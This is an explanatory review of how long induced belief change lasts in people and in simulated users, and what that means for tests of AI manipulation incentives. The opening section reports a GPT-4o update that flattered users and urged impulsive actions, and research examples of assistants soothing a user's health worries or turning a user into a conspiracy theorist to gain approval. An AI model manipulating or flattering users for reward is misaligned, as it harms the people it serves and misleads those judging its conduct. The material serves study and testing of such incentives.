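# How long induced belief change lasts in people and in simulated users, and what the difference does to tests for manipulation

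## Belief change, simulated users and the incentive to manipulate

When an advertisement, an article or a conversation changes what a person believes, the change usually shrinks over the following days and weeks, though some of it can last for months. Political scientists and psychologists have measured this fading for decades, mostly to learn whether campaigns and news coverage have lasting effects on opinion. Their measurements are now relevant to testing artificial intelligence. Developers train some chatbots and recommender systems (the programs that choose what appears in a feed) partly on users' approval, and such a system can sometimes gain more approval by changing users than by serving them well. Researchers look for this behaviour mostly in testbeds, which are simulated settings where a program, called a simulated user, stands in for the person. The simulated user needs a rule for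 how a changed belief develops over time, and the usual rules are much cruder than human forgetting.

### How approval can reward changing the user

Chatbot developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. People's approval of a response can be part of its score. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed several changes that together had weakened its main reward signal, and noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable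 responses". It had already conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A system can win approval by flattering people as they are or by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Better predictions raise the score, and so does any shift in the audience that makes clicks easier to predict, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. The manipulation incentive is the extra reward that a system can gain by changing users' beliefs or preferences instead of serving users as they are. This incentive depends on the scoring and the user, and it doesn't imply that the system has a motive. The paper also distinguishes the presence of an incentive from a system's pursuit of it, because training may never produce the behaviour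 that would earn the extra reward.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose the developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. Having her worries soothed satisfies Alice more than constant encouragement to eat well, so the assistant soothes them, and she goes back to fast food without worrying. She is truly satisfied at the end, though she might have found that outcome horrifying when she gave the instruction.

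Whether such a move increases total reward depends on the horizon, the number of future steps whose reward the system is trained to maximize. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob dislikes it the first time, which gives the system a reward of −100. He likes it from then on, and each further showing gives a reward of 100. The total is zero over two steps and positive over three or more. A longer horizon can also help. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will show it, while one with a longer horizon has an incentive to stop.

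### Why the users are simulated

Testing a system for manipulation by letting people use it can take months and thousands of participants, as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows. The researchers built their own chatbot platform and gave 3,160 participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to the platform, 40% of that group never saw the policy mentioned. The effect on attitudes was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

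That experiment tested one fixed instruction, but reinforcement learning revises the system repeatedly. Each revision would need new human conversations, some of them with a system that had already learned to do harm. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives cost and risk as two reasons for training on simulated users. A third is that a real person's preferences can't be observed directly, only the choices that follow from them, so nobody can check a measure of preference change against the truth. In a simulation, the modeller can make that check because they set the preferences themselves. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that simulated users allow cheap, repeatable experiments and supply training data where real data are scarce or sensitive.

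### What a program does with a changed mind

Simulated users come in two main kinds. The older kind is a set of equations. The user is a list of numbers, the preference state, which says how much the user likes each sort of content, and a formula updates the list after every item shown. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) gives a general form:

next preference = current preference + γ × (effect of the item shown) + noise

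where γ sets how strongly exposure moves the user. The effect term is where the psychology goes. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), for instance, it expresses biased assimilation, the tendency to take in new material in a way that suits existing leanings. Nothing in the general form pulls a preference back towards its starting point, unless the modeller writes such a pull into the effect term.

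The newer kind of simulated user is a prompted language model. The researcher describes a person in a prompt, and the model answers as that person would or grades the system's replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a training experiment with such users, in which conversations lasted one or two turns. The simulated user's beliefs have to come from the text in the model's context, because the user has no separate store of beliefs.

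Alice, from the earlier example, can first be modelled as an equation. Her worry about her health is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.8, and one soothing conversation lowers it to 0.5. (The figures are only for illustration.) If nothing else changes the number, it is still 0.5 a year later. Alice is then a permanent-shift user, whose beliefs stay where they were moved until something moves them again. The assistant has to soothe her only once to get easy approval on every later order.

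But testbeds run in episodes, which are self-contained runs, such as single conversations, after which the environment starts again. If each conversation is an episode, the program resets Alice's worry to 0.8 before the next one, and the assistant has to start over. Alice is then a resetting user, who starts every episode with her original beliefs and no memory of earlier episodes. The equations are the same, and only the point where the developer ends each run has changed. If an episode contained fifty orders, Alice would keep her new opinion through all fifty and lose it when the next episode began.

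If Alice is simulated by a prompted language model, the prompt states her worry. Within a conversation, the soothing messages stay in the transcript and affect her replies. When the program clears the transcript and loads the same prompt, she resets to her original level of worry. A developer could instead carry over a note that Alice no longer worries about her health. The note would not change over time, so she would be roughly a permanent-shift user.

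Theoretical results can depend a good deal on this choice. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of simple models, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user if the influenced user yields a higher average reward. One condition defining that class is that the user, once changed, can never change back.

Language models prompted to act as users may not change their beliefs as people do, even within a single conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message from a persuasive AI. About half barely changed their belief. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then partly changed back. Plainly prompted language models did not reproduce this pattern. They scored 65 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people,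 but the judge was also a language model, so the exact scores may be somewhat unreliable. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than real users and more similar to one another.

### Measuring what remains in people

Experimenters measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to a persuasive treatment or a control group, because a before-and-after comparison would include opinion changes that the message didn't cause. The persuasion effect is the average difference in belief or attitude between the two groups afterwards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it by text with an AI system that argued for the stance, while a control group chatted with a model about something neutral. Among those who answered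 the same questions again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9.

Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate one, and the researchers calculate it as 14% here. Coppock (2017) sets out the method in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* and says that both effects must be estimated only on people who answer both times. If the people who came back were also the easiest to persuade, dividing their later effect by everybody's immediate effect would overstate how much had lasted.

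Retention is measured for a group, so it doesn't show how long any individual's belief change lasts. Coppock imagines a sample in which half the people shift by one point at once and later shift back, while the other half shift by one point only later. The group's retention is 100%, even though everyone who shifted at first has shifted back. No experiment can exclude this extreme case, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. A modeller who gives every simulated user the retention of a human group is therefore assuming that individuals retain changes at the group's rate. Estimates of retention are also too imprecise to be useful when the immediate effect is tiny. In one of Coppock's 18 experiments, the estimate was 99%, with a standard error of 114 percentage points.

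### Two curves for fading

A simulation needs retention at every moment, and follow-ups supply it at one or two. A curve has to fill the gaps. The simplest one fades at a constant rate:

R(t) = exp(-kt)

R(t) is the retention after time t, and k is the decay rate. The effect shrinks by the same proportion each day. Its half-life, the time it takes to halve, is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k. If k is 0.1 per day, the half-life is about seven days and about 5% of the effect remains after a month.

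Human data often look different. In one experiment Coppock had people read newspaper opinion pieces and questioned them again twice. Retention was 52% after 10 days. At a constant rate it should have fallen to about 14% by day 30, and it was 50%. A second formula allows for this:

R(t) = f + (1 - f)exp(-kt)

Here f is the durable residue, the fraction of the effect that remains after the fast early fading. Setting f at 0.5 and k at 0.32 per day reproduces both of Coppock's figures. The part that fades then has a half-life of about two days, but the whole effect has no half-life because it never drops below half its initial size. The fit is only weak evidence for the model, since two free parameters can nearly always match two measurements. A residue that looks flat over a month may also shrink over a year.

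A half-life is hard to interpret without knowing which curve was fitted, because different curves can give very different half-lives for the same data. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) studied television advertising in the 2000 American presidential election. The constant-rate curve gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power function, which drops steeply and then flattens out, gave 2 days from the same surveys.

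### What can distort the figures

Dropout between the first survey and the second biases the comparison when different sorts of people drop out of each group. If people who regretted being persuaded by a chatbot were the most likely to ignore the second invitation, the effect would look more durable than it was. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 924 of 1,104 participants came back after a week, and dropout rates did not differ between conditions. Equal rates make this bias less likely but don't rule it out, because the groups may still lose different sorts of people. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also reweighted their sample and calculated how far uneven dropout could have shifted the result, and they still found that AI had an advantage over human persuaders.

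The control group can drift too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed about fifty people for two weeks with an index of how far their moral judgments had moved. The index nearly doubled after the persuasive chatbot, from 0.087 to 0.158, but it also rose in the control group, from -0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, which is hardly any growth in so small a sample.

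Participants may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would inflate measured retention. To guard against this, Coppock varied the layout of the answer options in some of the follow-ups and found a negligible difference. Politeness could instead make retention look too low, if people say what the researcher seems to want to hear straight after the treatment but not ten days later, because the immediate effect would then be overstated.

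Studies often say that an effect "persists" when they mean only that it is still statistically detectable. The 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found after some months persist in this sense, although six sevenths of the original effect had gone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes attitude changes as durable with between 36% and 42% of the effect left after one month. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat an effect as gone because it is no longer statistically significant. Coppock cites an older experiment in which an effect of 0.71 points on a seven-point scale fell to 0.41 after ten days. Only about half the sample had returned, and the later figure was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71.

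### The question for tests of manipulation

The second formula covers both extremes among simulated users. It gives the permanent-shift user when f = 1, so that nothing fades, and the resetting user when f = 0 and k is so large that nothing survives until the next episode. People fall in between, but a test run at either extreme will still produce a figure for the manipulation incentive. What can we infer from that figure about long-run manipulation when the users in the test forget too fast or never forget?

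Resetting and permanent-shift users are likely to cause opposite errors in tests for manipulation. With a resetting user, a manipulation has to gain more reward than it loses before the episode ends, so a test may miss an incentive that would exist with people who remember for a few weeks. With a permanent-shift user, a single manipulation that loses reward at first keeps producing gains until the end of the horizon, so a test may find an incentive that ordinary forgetting would shrink or remove. Estimating the size of this difference requires working out how much reward a manipulation gains when its effect resets, fades or stays. Fading also makes it possible to gain by renewing the manipulation each time it starts to wear off, which is never necessary with a permanent-shift user.

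## How quickly ordinary persuasion fades in people, and why

How long people keep a changed belief depends heavily on what persuaded them. The effect of a television advertisement can disappear within a day, while some ten-minute conversations still have a measurable effect after three months.

### Advertising

The clearest evidence on campaign advertising comes from Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. In January of that year, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly varied when his television advertisements started in different parts of the state and how heavily they ran, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage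 points higher in the weeks when the advertisements ran. In the week after, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

In an observational study of the 2000 presidential election, Hill and colleagues linked about 12,000 survey interviews to the advertisements broadcast in each respondent's area over the previous six weeks. Per viewing, an advertisement shown on the day of the interview had 38 times as much influence as one shown earlier. Between 5% and 10% of the effect remained after six weeks, and they estimated an overall half-life of about four days. Campaigns choose where to advertise, so other campaign activity could have produced some of this pattern. As a check, the researchers examined the 7% of respondents who never watched television news and found no visible effect of the advertisements on them.

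In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House of Representatives, the effect of advertising had a half-life of only one or two days and was undetectable after about five. Few of those candidates advertised early, however, so a small lasting effect could easily have gone undetected.

People apparently vote on these short-lived opinions as well as reporting them to interviewers, even though many would no longer hold them a week later. Hill and colleagues tested this with county voting returns from 2000. Advertisements shown on the day before the election had about 28 times as much influence on votes as those shown over the preceding six weeks, close to the ratio in the surveys.

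The effects of advertisements about issues last no longer. Kalla and Broockman (2021), in *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves*, randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group advertisements about immigration or discrimination against transgender people. They also randomized whether each voter was scheduled to be surveyed while the advertisements were running, one day after they stopped, or three days after. Three of the four advertisements hardly changed opinion. The fourth did, but its effect was gone within a day.

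### Opinion pieces and corrections

The effects of written arguments last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports in full the experiment behind the earlier two-part curve. The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them one of five libertarian opinion pieces or nothing. Reading took two to four minutes. The average immediate effect was 0.52 standard deviations, a figure corrected in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. The effect had halved by day 10 but, to the researchers' surprise, had hardly fallen any further by day 30.

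They suggest that the immediate effect came partly from priming, because the article had just brought certain considerations to mind, and partly from information, which readers kept. This reading of the curve is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the two separately.

The effects of correcting false claims fade in much the same way at first. In eight experiments during the 2020 American election, researchers showed people fact-checks and questioned them again later. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* recomputes the results from the data on 17,629 participants and finds that 48.9% of the effect remained after one week and 34.3% after more than two. The original article had mistakenly reported 66% and 50%. The confidence interval for the 34.3% figure runs from −7% to 76%, so we can't tell from these data whether any of the effect was left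 by then.

Individual corrections also varied a good deal around the average. The researchers followed only six for more than two weeks. One of them, about a remark attributed to Donald Trump on the separation of children, hardly faded. None of the other five had an effect distinguishable from zero by then.

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two more experiments, with 6,983 participants, in which the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks. So opinion pieces and fact-checks both lose about half their effect in the first week or ten days, but only the effect of opinion pieces seems to hold steady afterwards. This may be because readers spend several minutes following an opinion piece's connected argument about a policy, but get only one isolated fact to remember from a fact-check. Nobody has compared the two in the same experiment.

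### Conversations at the door and on screen

The most durable effects in this literature come from deep canvassing, in which canvassers knock on doors unannounced, ask people about their views and experiences, and avoid judging the answers. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers asked one group about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with the lives of transgender people. A comparison group talked about recycling. The conversations about being judged lasted about ten minutes and raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Voters who had them were still more accepting than the comparison group in every survey up to three months later.

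Kalla and Broockman (2019) then ran three larger experiments, reported in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. The first was about unauthorized immigrants and reached 2,374 people in Tennessee and California. Some had the full conversation, in which they and the canvasser exchanged personal stories. Others heard the same arguments and corrections without the stories, and a third group had a brief chat about something unrelated. The full conversation raised support for inclusive policies by 0.11 standard deviations after about a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. The arguments alone had no detectable effect.

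The other two experiments tested the method on prejudice against transgender people, as the Miami study had. The average effects were 0.08 standard deviations in person and 0.04 by telephone, compared with 0.16 in Miami. The result therefore replicated, but the effect was at most half as large.

Attitude changes produced by conversation can fade within months. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired American Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about twelve minutes. Everyone described their perfect day, but only some knew that their partner supported the other party. Immediately afterwards, those who knew felt 0.34 standard deviations warmer towards the other party's voters than those who didn't. Three months later the difference was −0.02. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral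 Attitudes?* (2025), deep canvassing had raised support for reducing the number of people in jail when measured one week later, but the effect had limited durability at six months.

The table summarizes the main results. The advertising studies surveyed different people at each time point, so their figures do not measure retention in the strict sense defined earlier. The doorstep studies took no measurements on the day of the conversation.

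| Study | What people received | Participants | Time of later measurement | Share of the first measured effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Television ads for a governor | About 1,000 interviews a day | Following week | None |
| Hill and colleagues | Presidential television ads | About 12,000 | Six weeks | 5–10% |
| Hill and colleagues | Television ads for lower offices | 3,002 | About five days | None detectable |
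| Kalla and Broockman | Television ads on issues | 31,404 | One day | None, for the one ad that persuaded |
| Coppock and colleagues | Newspaper opinion pieces | 3,571 | 10 and 30 days | About 50% both times |
| *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* | Fact-checks | 17,629 | One week; over two weeks | 49%; 34%, not distinguishable from zero |
| *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* | Fact-checks | 6,983 | Two weeks | Little |
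| Broockman and Kalla | Doorstep talk about transgender people | 501 | Three months | Clear effect, share uncertain |
| Kalla and Broockman | Doorstep talk about immigrants | 2,374 | Three to six months | About 73% of the one-week effect |
| Santoro and Broockman | Video call with a supporter of the other party | 478 | Three months | None |

### Forgetting, and thinking it through

The simplest explanation for fading is that people forget what they heard. Whether forgetting a message also undoes its effect depends on how they formed their opinion. Hill and colleagues describe two possibilities from psychology. In memory-based evaluation, a person has no stored opinion and forms one when asked, from whatever comes to mind, so the message matters only as long as its content is easy to recall. In online processing, the person judges each piece of information as it arrives and updates a stored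 opinion, which can last after they have forgotten the reasons for it.

Laboratory experiments have found both lasting and fading effects. Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1996), whose work Hill and colleagues review, had people read the policy positions of fictitious candidates in one sitting and judge the candidates later. The judgments reflected all the positions, including those the readers could no longer recall, as online processing predicts. Mitchell (2012) spread the positions over several weeks, which is closer to how people follow an election, and found that each week's new position dominated that week's judgment.

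Hill and colleagues expect any audience to include many people who form opinions from memory and a few who store a verdict. That mixture would produce both the fast early fall and the part of the effect that lasts. They think it also explains why the advertisements with the largest immediate effects faded fastest. Someone with no settled view is easily influenced by the latest message, and then by the next one. A candidate who ran twice as many advertisements as the opponent gained about 2.5 points the same day in the lower races and 0.5 in the presidential race, but only the presidential effect lasted. Less educated voters also moved further than those with a middling education, and moved back sooner.

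If storing a verdict takes effort, people who think harder about a message should keep more of its effect. In another experiment that Hill and colleagues discuss, Chong and Druckman gave people strong arguments about urban growth. Most of the change in opinion was gone after 21 days, except in a small group who scored highest on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how inclined someone is to think effortfully. This fits the theory, but people who enjoy thinking differ from others in many ways, and any of those differences could have made the change last.

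Experiments that make people put in the effort are better evidence. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists had people write out their reactions to a message, or confronted them with what their views implied about their values, and this often made the change last longer. Deep canvassers similarly ask people to explain their views and to say whether the conversation changed them. But in the second of the three later canvassing experiments, using personal stories only from a video worked as well as also having voters tell their own, so the lasting effects did not require voters to produce a story themselves.

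Forgetting also can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment with issue advertisements, voters remembered seeing the ads and even remembered a fact from one, but their opinions had hardly changed. Remembering a message is evidently not enough to be persuaded by it, so testing memory is a poor substitute for measuring belief again.

### Competing messages and old beliefs

A changed opinion may also fade because people hear the other side. Broockman and Kalla tested this. Six weeks after the Miami conversations, they asked everyone about a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The group that had discussed the subject was 0.36 points more supportive than the other group on a scale from −3 to 3. They then showed everyone an attack advertisement from a campaign elsewhere. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them was still 0.40 points. By three months the advertisement's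 effect had worn off and the gap was 0.30. The estimates are imprecise, but they show no sign that one opposing message cancelled the conversation's effect. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* found that a counter-message made the effect less durable, so the Miami result may not hold for other subjects.

The timing of the fading is a bigger problem for this explanation. People who read an opinion piece about tax or climate change presumably encounter opposing views at a fairly steady rate over the next month. If those views were weakening the effect, it should have kept shrinking after day 10, but it did not. And when an advertisement's effect disappears within a day, viewers have had little time to encounter opposing views.

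Later messages on the same side can make an effect look more durable than it is. Hill and colleagues mention a study of presidential campaigns in which the effects of televised debates lasted through a ten-day window. News programmes discussed who won during those days, so viewers may have been responding to the new coverage.

A new belief could also fade because the old one still has support. Most beliefs are supported by other beliefs, by habit and by the people around us, and one conversation changes none of these. Santoro and Broockman give this as one reason to expect the warmth from their video calls to fade, since participants went straight back to the social surroundings that had made them hostile. They also thought such calls unlikely to give people new information to think through, and their experiment can't separate the two reasons.

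The opinion pieces provide a partial test of whether old beliefs pull people back to their earlier opinions. All five argued for libertarian policies, which generally conflict more with a Democrat's other beliefs than with a Republican's. If old beliefs caused most of the fading, the effect should have faded faster among Democrats. Republicans did move further at first, by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale against 0.58 for Democrats, but Coppock and colleagues found a similar pattern of fading in both parties and among independents. Party is a rough measure of what someone believes about railway funding, so more specific beliefs may still pull people back.

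### Changing back or becoming less sure

The average effect of persuasion can shrink because people return to their old belief or because they only become less sure of the new one. Suppose Maria thinks a false claim is probably true. A fact-check convinces her that it is definitely false, and two weeks later she rates it as probably false. Her rating has moved partway back, but she still accepts the correction. If she had gone back to "probably true", the correction would have failed. A group average combines people like her with people who have changed back completely.

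Answers to one question in the opinion-piece experiment hint that readers returned to their old opinion rather than becoming unsure. The question was whether the government should spend more or less on transport, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant spending about the same. People who had read nothing on the subject averaged 2.9, which leans towards spending more, while those who had just read the article against it averaged about 3.3. If readers had later become unsure and drifted to the middle, they would have moved further in the article's direction. Instead, the effect on a broader scale that included this question roughly halved within ten days. This reasoning assumes that unsure people choose the middle answer, and the researchers didn't ask how sure anyone was.

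In the immigration canvass, a fair part of the lasting effect may have been people holding an existing view more firmly. Averaged over all the follow-up surveys, the full conversation raised the share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, and that increase was not quite statistically significant.

A simulation of persuasion needs a different rule for each kind of fading. To model a person who returns to the old belief, it has to move the belief back towards its starting point. To model a person who loses confidence, it has to track certainty separately, so that certainty can fall while the belief stays on the same side of the question.

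### When influence grows with time

A message sometimes becomes more persuasive over time. People who distrust its source may discount it at first, then forget who said it but remember the argument. Psychologists call the resulting growth in influence the sleeper effect. In an experiment by Kelman and Hovland (1953), high-school students heard the same talk from a speaker introduced as either trustworthy or disreputable. The trusted speaker was more persuasive at first, but three weeks later the difference had disappeared. It returned among students when the experimenters reminded them who had spoken.

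Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect, and in 1974 Gillig and Greenwald asked whether it was time to abandon the idea. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that the effect occurs, but only when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them have a strong initial impact. Persuasion grows more over time when people learn the reason for doubt after the message.

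The mechanism needs no new process, only two effects that fade at different rates:

influence at time t = m × exp(-at) - c × exp(-bt)

Here m is the initial push from the arguments and c is the initial discount for the source, while a and b are the rates at which they fade. Influence grows at first whenever c × b is larger than m × a. As an invented example, suppose the arguments add 10 points with a half-life of 30 days, and distrust of the source subtracts 8 points with a half-life of 5 days. The net influence is 2 points at first, 5.9 after ten days and 4.9 after thirty. Retention at day 10 is nearly 300%, which neither of the fading curves described earlier can represent.

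None of the studies in the table found this kind of growth. Most of them used sources that people had no strong reason to distrust, so they were poorly suited to detecting it.

### Reminders and repeated doses

Reminders help to show why an effect fades. A small cue should restore the effect if the content no longer comes to mind, but it should do much less if people have gone back to their old belief or been persuaded by an opposing argument. The second experiment in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* randomized the delay before the follow-up and tested "accuracy reminders", meant to keep a correction easy to recall. The reminders made the correction's effect last significantly longer.

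That result supports the forgetting explanation, at least for corrections. But a reminder that restates the correction also repeats the persuasion, which could work whatever caused the fading. Kelman and Hovland's reminder is a better test because it only told the students who the speaker had been, with no new argument. That was enough to restore the difference between the two speakers' effects. The students had lost the link between the talk and the speaker, but they could use it again once reminded of it.

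Repetition is less informative about why persuasion fades, but it matters more in practice. Hill and colleagues estimate that a presidential candidate who keeps a two-to-one advantage in advertisements for six weeks gains 2.9 points on election day, about six times the 0.5-point same-day gain from one day of that advantage. In the lower races, six weeks of the same advantage bring 2.6 points, hardly more than a single day does. Hill and colleagues conclude that campaigns in those races can win votes through advertising only temporarily.

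If a persuader gives one equally effective dose of persuasion each day, and a share r of any effect remains from one day to the next, the total effect can never exceed 1/(1 - r) times that of a single dose. With a half-life of four days, r is about 0.84 and the ceiling is about 6.3 doses. If the persuader stops, half of the accumulated effect is gone in four days. If part of each dose's effect is permanent, there is no ceiling, and the total keeps growing as long as the doses continue. In reality people probably tire of hearing the same thing, so this calculation is only a guide.

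### Why some conversations last and most advertisements don't

In these experiments, being longer and more personal than an advertisement was not enough to make a conversation's effect last. The video calls between Democrats and Republicans were personal and lasted about twelve minutes, but their effect was gone after three months. In the immigration canvass, people who heard arguments without stories talked to a canvasser for about five minutes on average, and their views showed no detectable change even in the first week.

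The stories are a better candidate, because Kalla and Broockman randomized whether the conversation included them, although the version with stories was also about twice as long. They argue that people resist arguments partly because giving in would mean admitting a mistake, and that a story from someone who doesn't judge them is less threatening. Their theory explains why people are open to persuasion better than it explains why the change lasts for months. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separate several kinds of storytelling that earlier canvasses had combined. Their evidence favours perspective-getting, in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

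Canvassing can also fail or backfire. In *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026), canvassers argued against campaign finance reform but may have strengthened support for it. Their visits also made the issue more important to voters in both the short and the long term. So a conversation can lastingly change what people care about without moving their views in the intended direction.

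Part of the contrast with advertising probably comes from when researchers took their first measurement. They measured the effect of advertisements while these were still on the air, so they recorded the whole early decline. The first surveys after the doorstep conversations began three or four days later. By then a typical advertisement in a race for governor has lost most of its effect, and a conversation could have lost a good deal too. The 73% in the table is therefore a share of the effect that remained after about a week, and the share of the effect immediately after the conversation might be much smaller.

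One result suggests that the effects of conversation also fade quickly at first. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, a chatbot talked with participants about immigration, and their support for immigrants' interests, measured immediately afterwards, rose by 0.15 standard deviations. After five weeks, 30–40% of the initial effects remained. That leaves about 0.05, close to the 0.06 that human canvassers achieved after a month. The participants and questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the effects of conversations fade early much as those of advertisements do, and the main difference is that a larger effect remains.

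## Conspiracy and other false beliefs after a dialogue with AI

Dialogues with AI about conspiracy theories seem to be an exception to this early fading. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that a conversation of about eight minutes lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by a fifth, and that the reduction persisted two months later. Retention that high is rare in persuasion research, so it matters that the two-month result comes from a single sample and that the researchers have since had to correct their data.

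### The 2024 experiments

In the first of two experiments, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, then described one they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the description in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only participants who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more.

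The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory over three rounds. The model had received each person's reasons and rating, so it could respond to that person's evidence. The control group talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

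Belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, and the persuasion effect was 16.8 points. Just over a quarter of the treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. The second, larger experiment found an effect of 12.3 points. Belief fell even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview, though only by 5.8 points.

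Only the first experiment had follow-ups. Of its 774 participants, 631 answered the follow-up after ten days and 529 answered the one after two months.

### What "virtually undiminished" rests on

Costello and colleagues describe the effect as persisting "virtually undiminished" for at least two months. Their main evidence is the average belief of treated participants, estimated with a model that allows each person a different general level of belief. That average changed by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31) between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up. The change by day ten was also less than a point. Even at the upper end of the two-month interval, treated participants would have lost only about 2.3 points of the original 16.8-point effect, or 14%.

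This differs slightly from retention as defined earlier because it leaves out the control group. People who qualify for a study by giving a high rating tend to give a somewhat lower one next time, whatever happens in between. If belief fell among the controls over two months, the gap between the groups would shrink even if belief among the treated participants stayed the same.

The ratings of the 15 well-known theories show that this kind of drift occurred, and they allow a comparison with the control group. Participants' belief in theories they had accepted beforehand but had not discussed with the AI fell immediately by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group, a difference of 6.1 points. After two months the difference was 5.3 points, or about 88% of the initial difference. Some participants had dropped out by then, so the two figures don't come from exactly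 the same people.

Dropout is a bigger worry, because about a third of the participants were missing after two months, in nearly equal proportions in the two groups. Those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed, but that doesn't show whether they kept their new opinion. The researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, which lowered the effect to 12.7 points. But they put the missing share at 14%, which is close to the dropout at ten days, not two months. Applying the same assumption to the 32% of treated participants missing after two months leaves about 11.4 points, or 68% of the original effect. Even under this pessimistic assumption, the effect fades much more slowly than that of ordinary fact-checks, which lose about half their effect in a week.

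### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems with the study's data. According to Phelan's summary of the notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening criteria in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and an error in merging code had put extraneous spliced rows into the public dataset. The researchers had investigated after learning that some published values were hard to reproduce. They told *Science* that a corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and the journal began evaluating it.

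Part of the inconsistency is visible in the original article, which gives samples of 774 and 1,553 people for the two experiments, a total of 2,327, but gives 2,190 in the abstract. The researchers released corrected files in September 2026 as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. These contain 748 and 1,346 people after screening, and the primary analyses include the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation.

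The description of the corrected files still reports both main findings, a reduction of about 20% and an effect that remains after two months. It doesn't give new follow-up estimates, so the two-month figures above are still those from 2024. All the evidence on persistence comes from the first experiment, where the correction removed a net total of only 26 people. A change that small could hardly overturn the finding that the effect lasts, unless the correction also replaced many of the participants.

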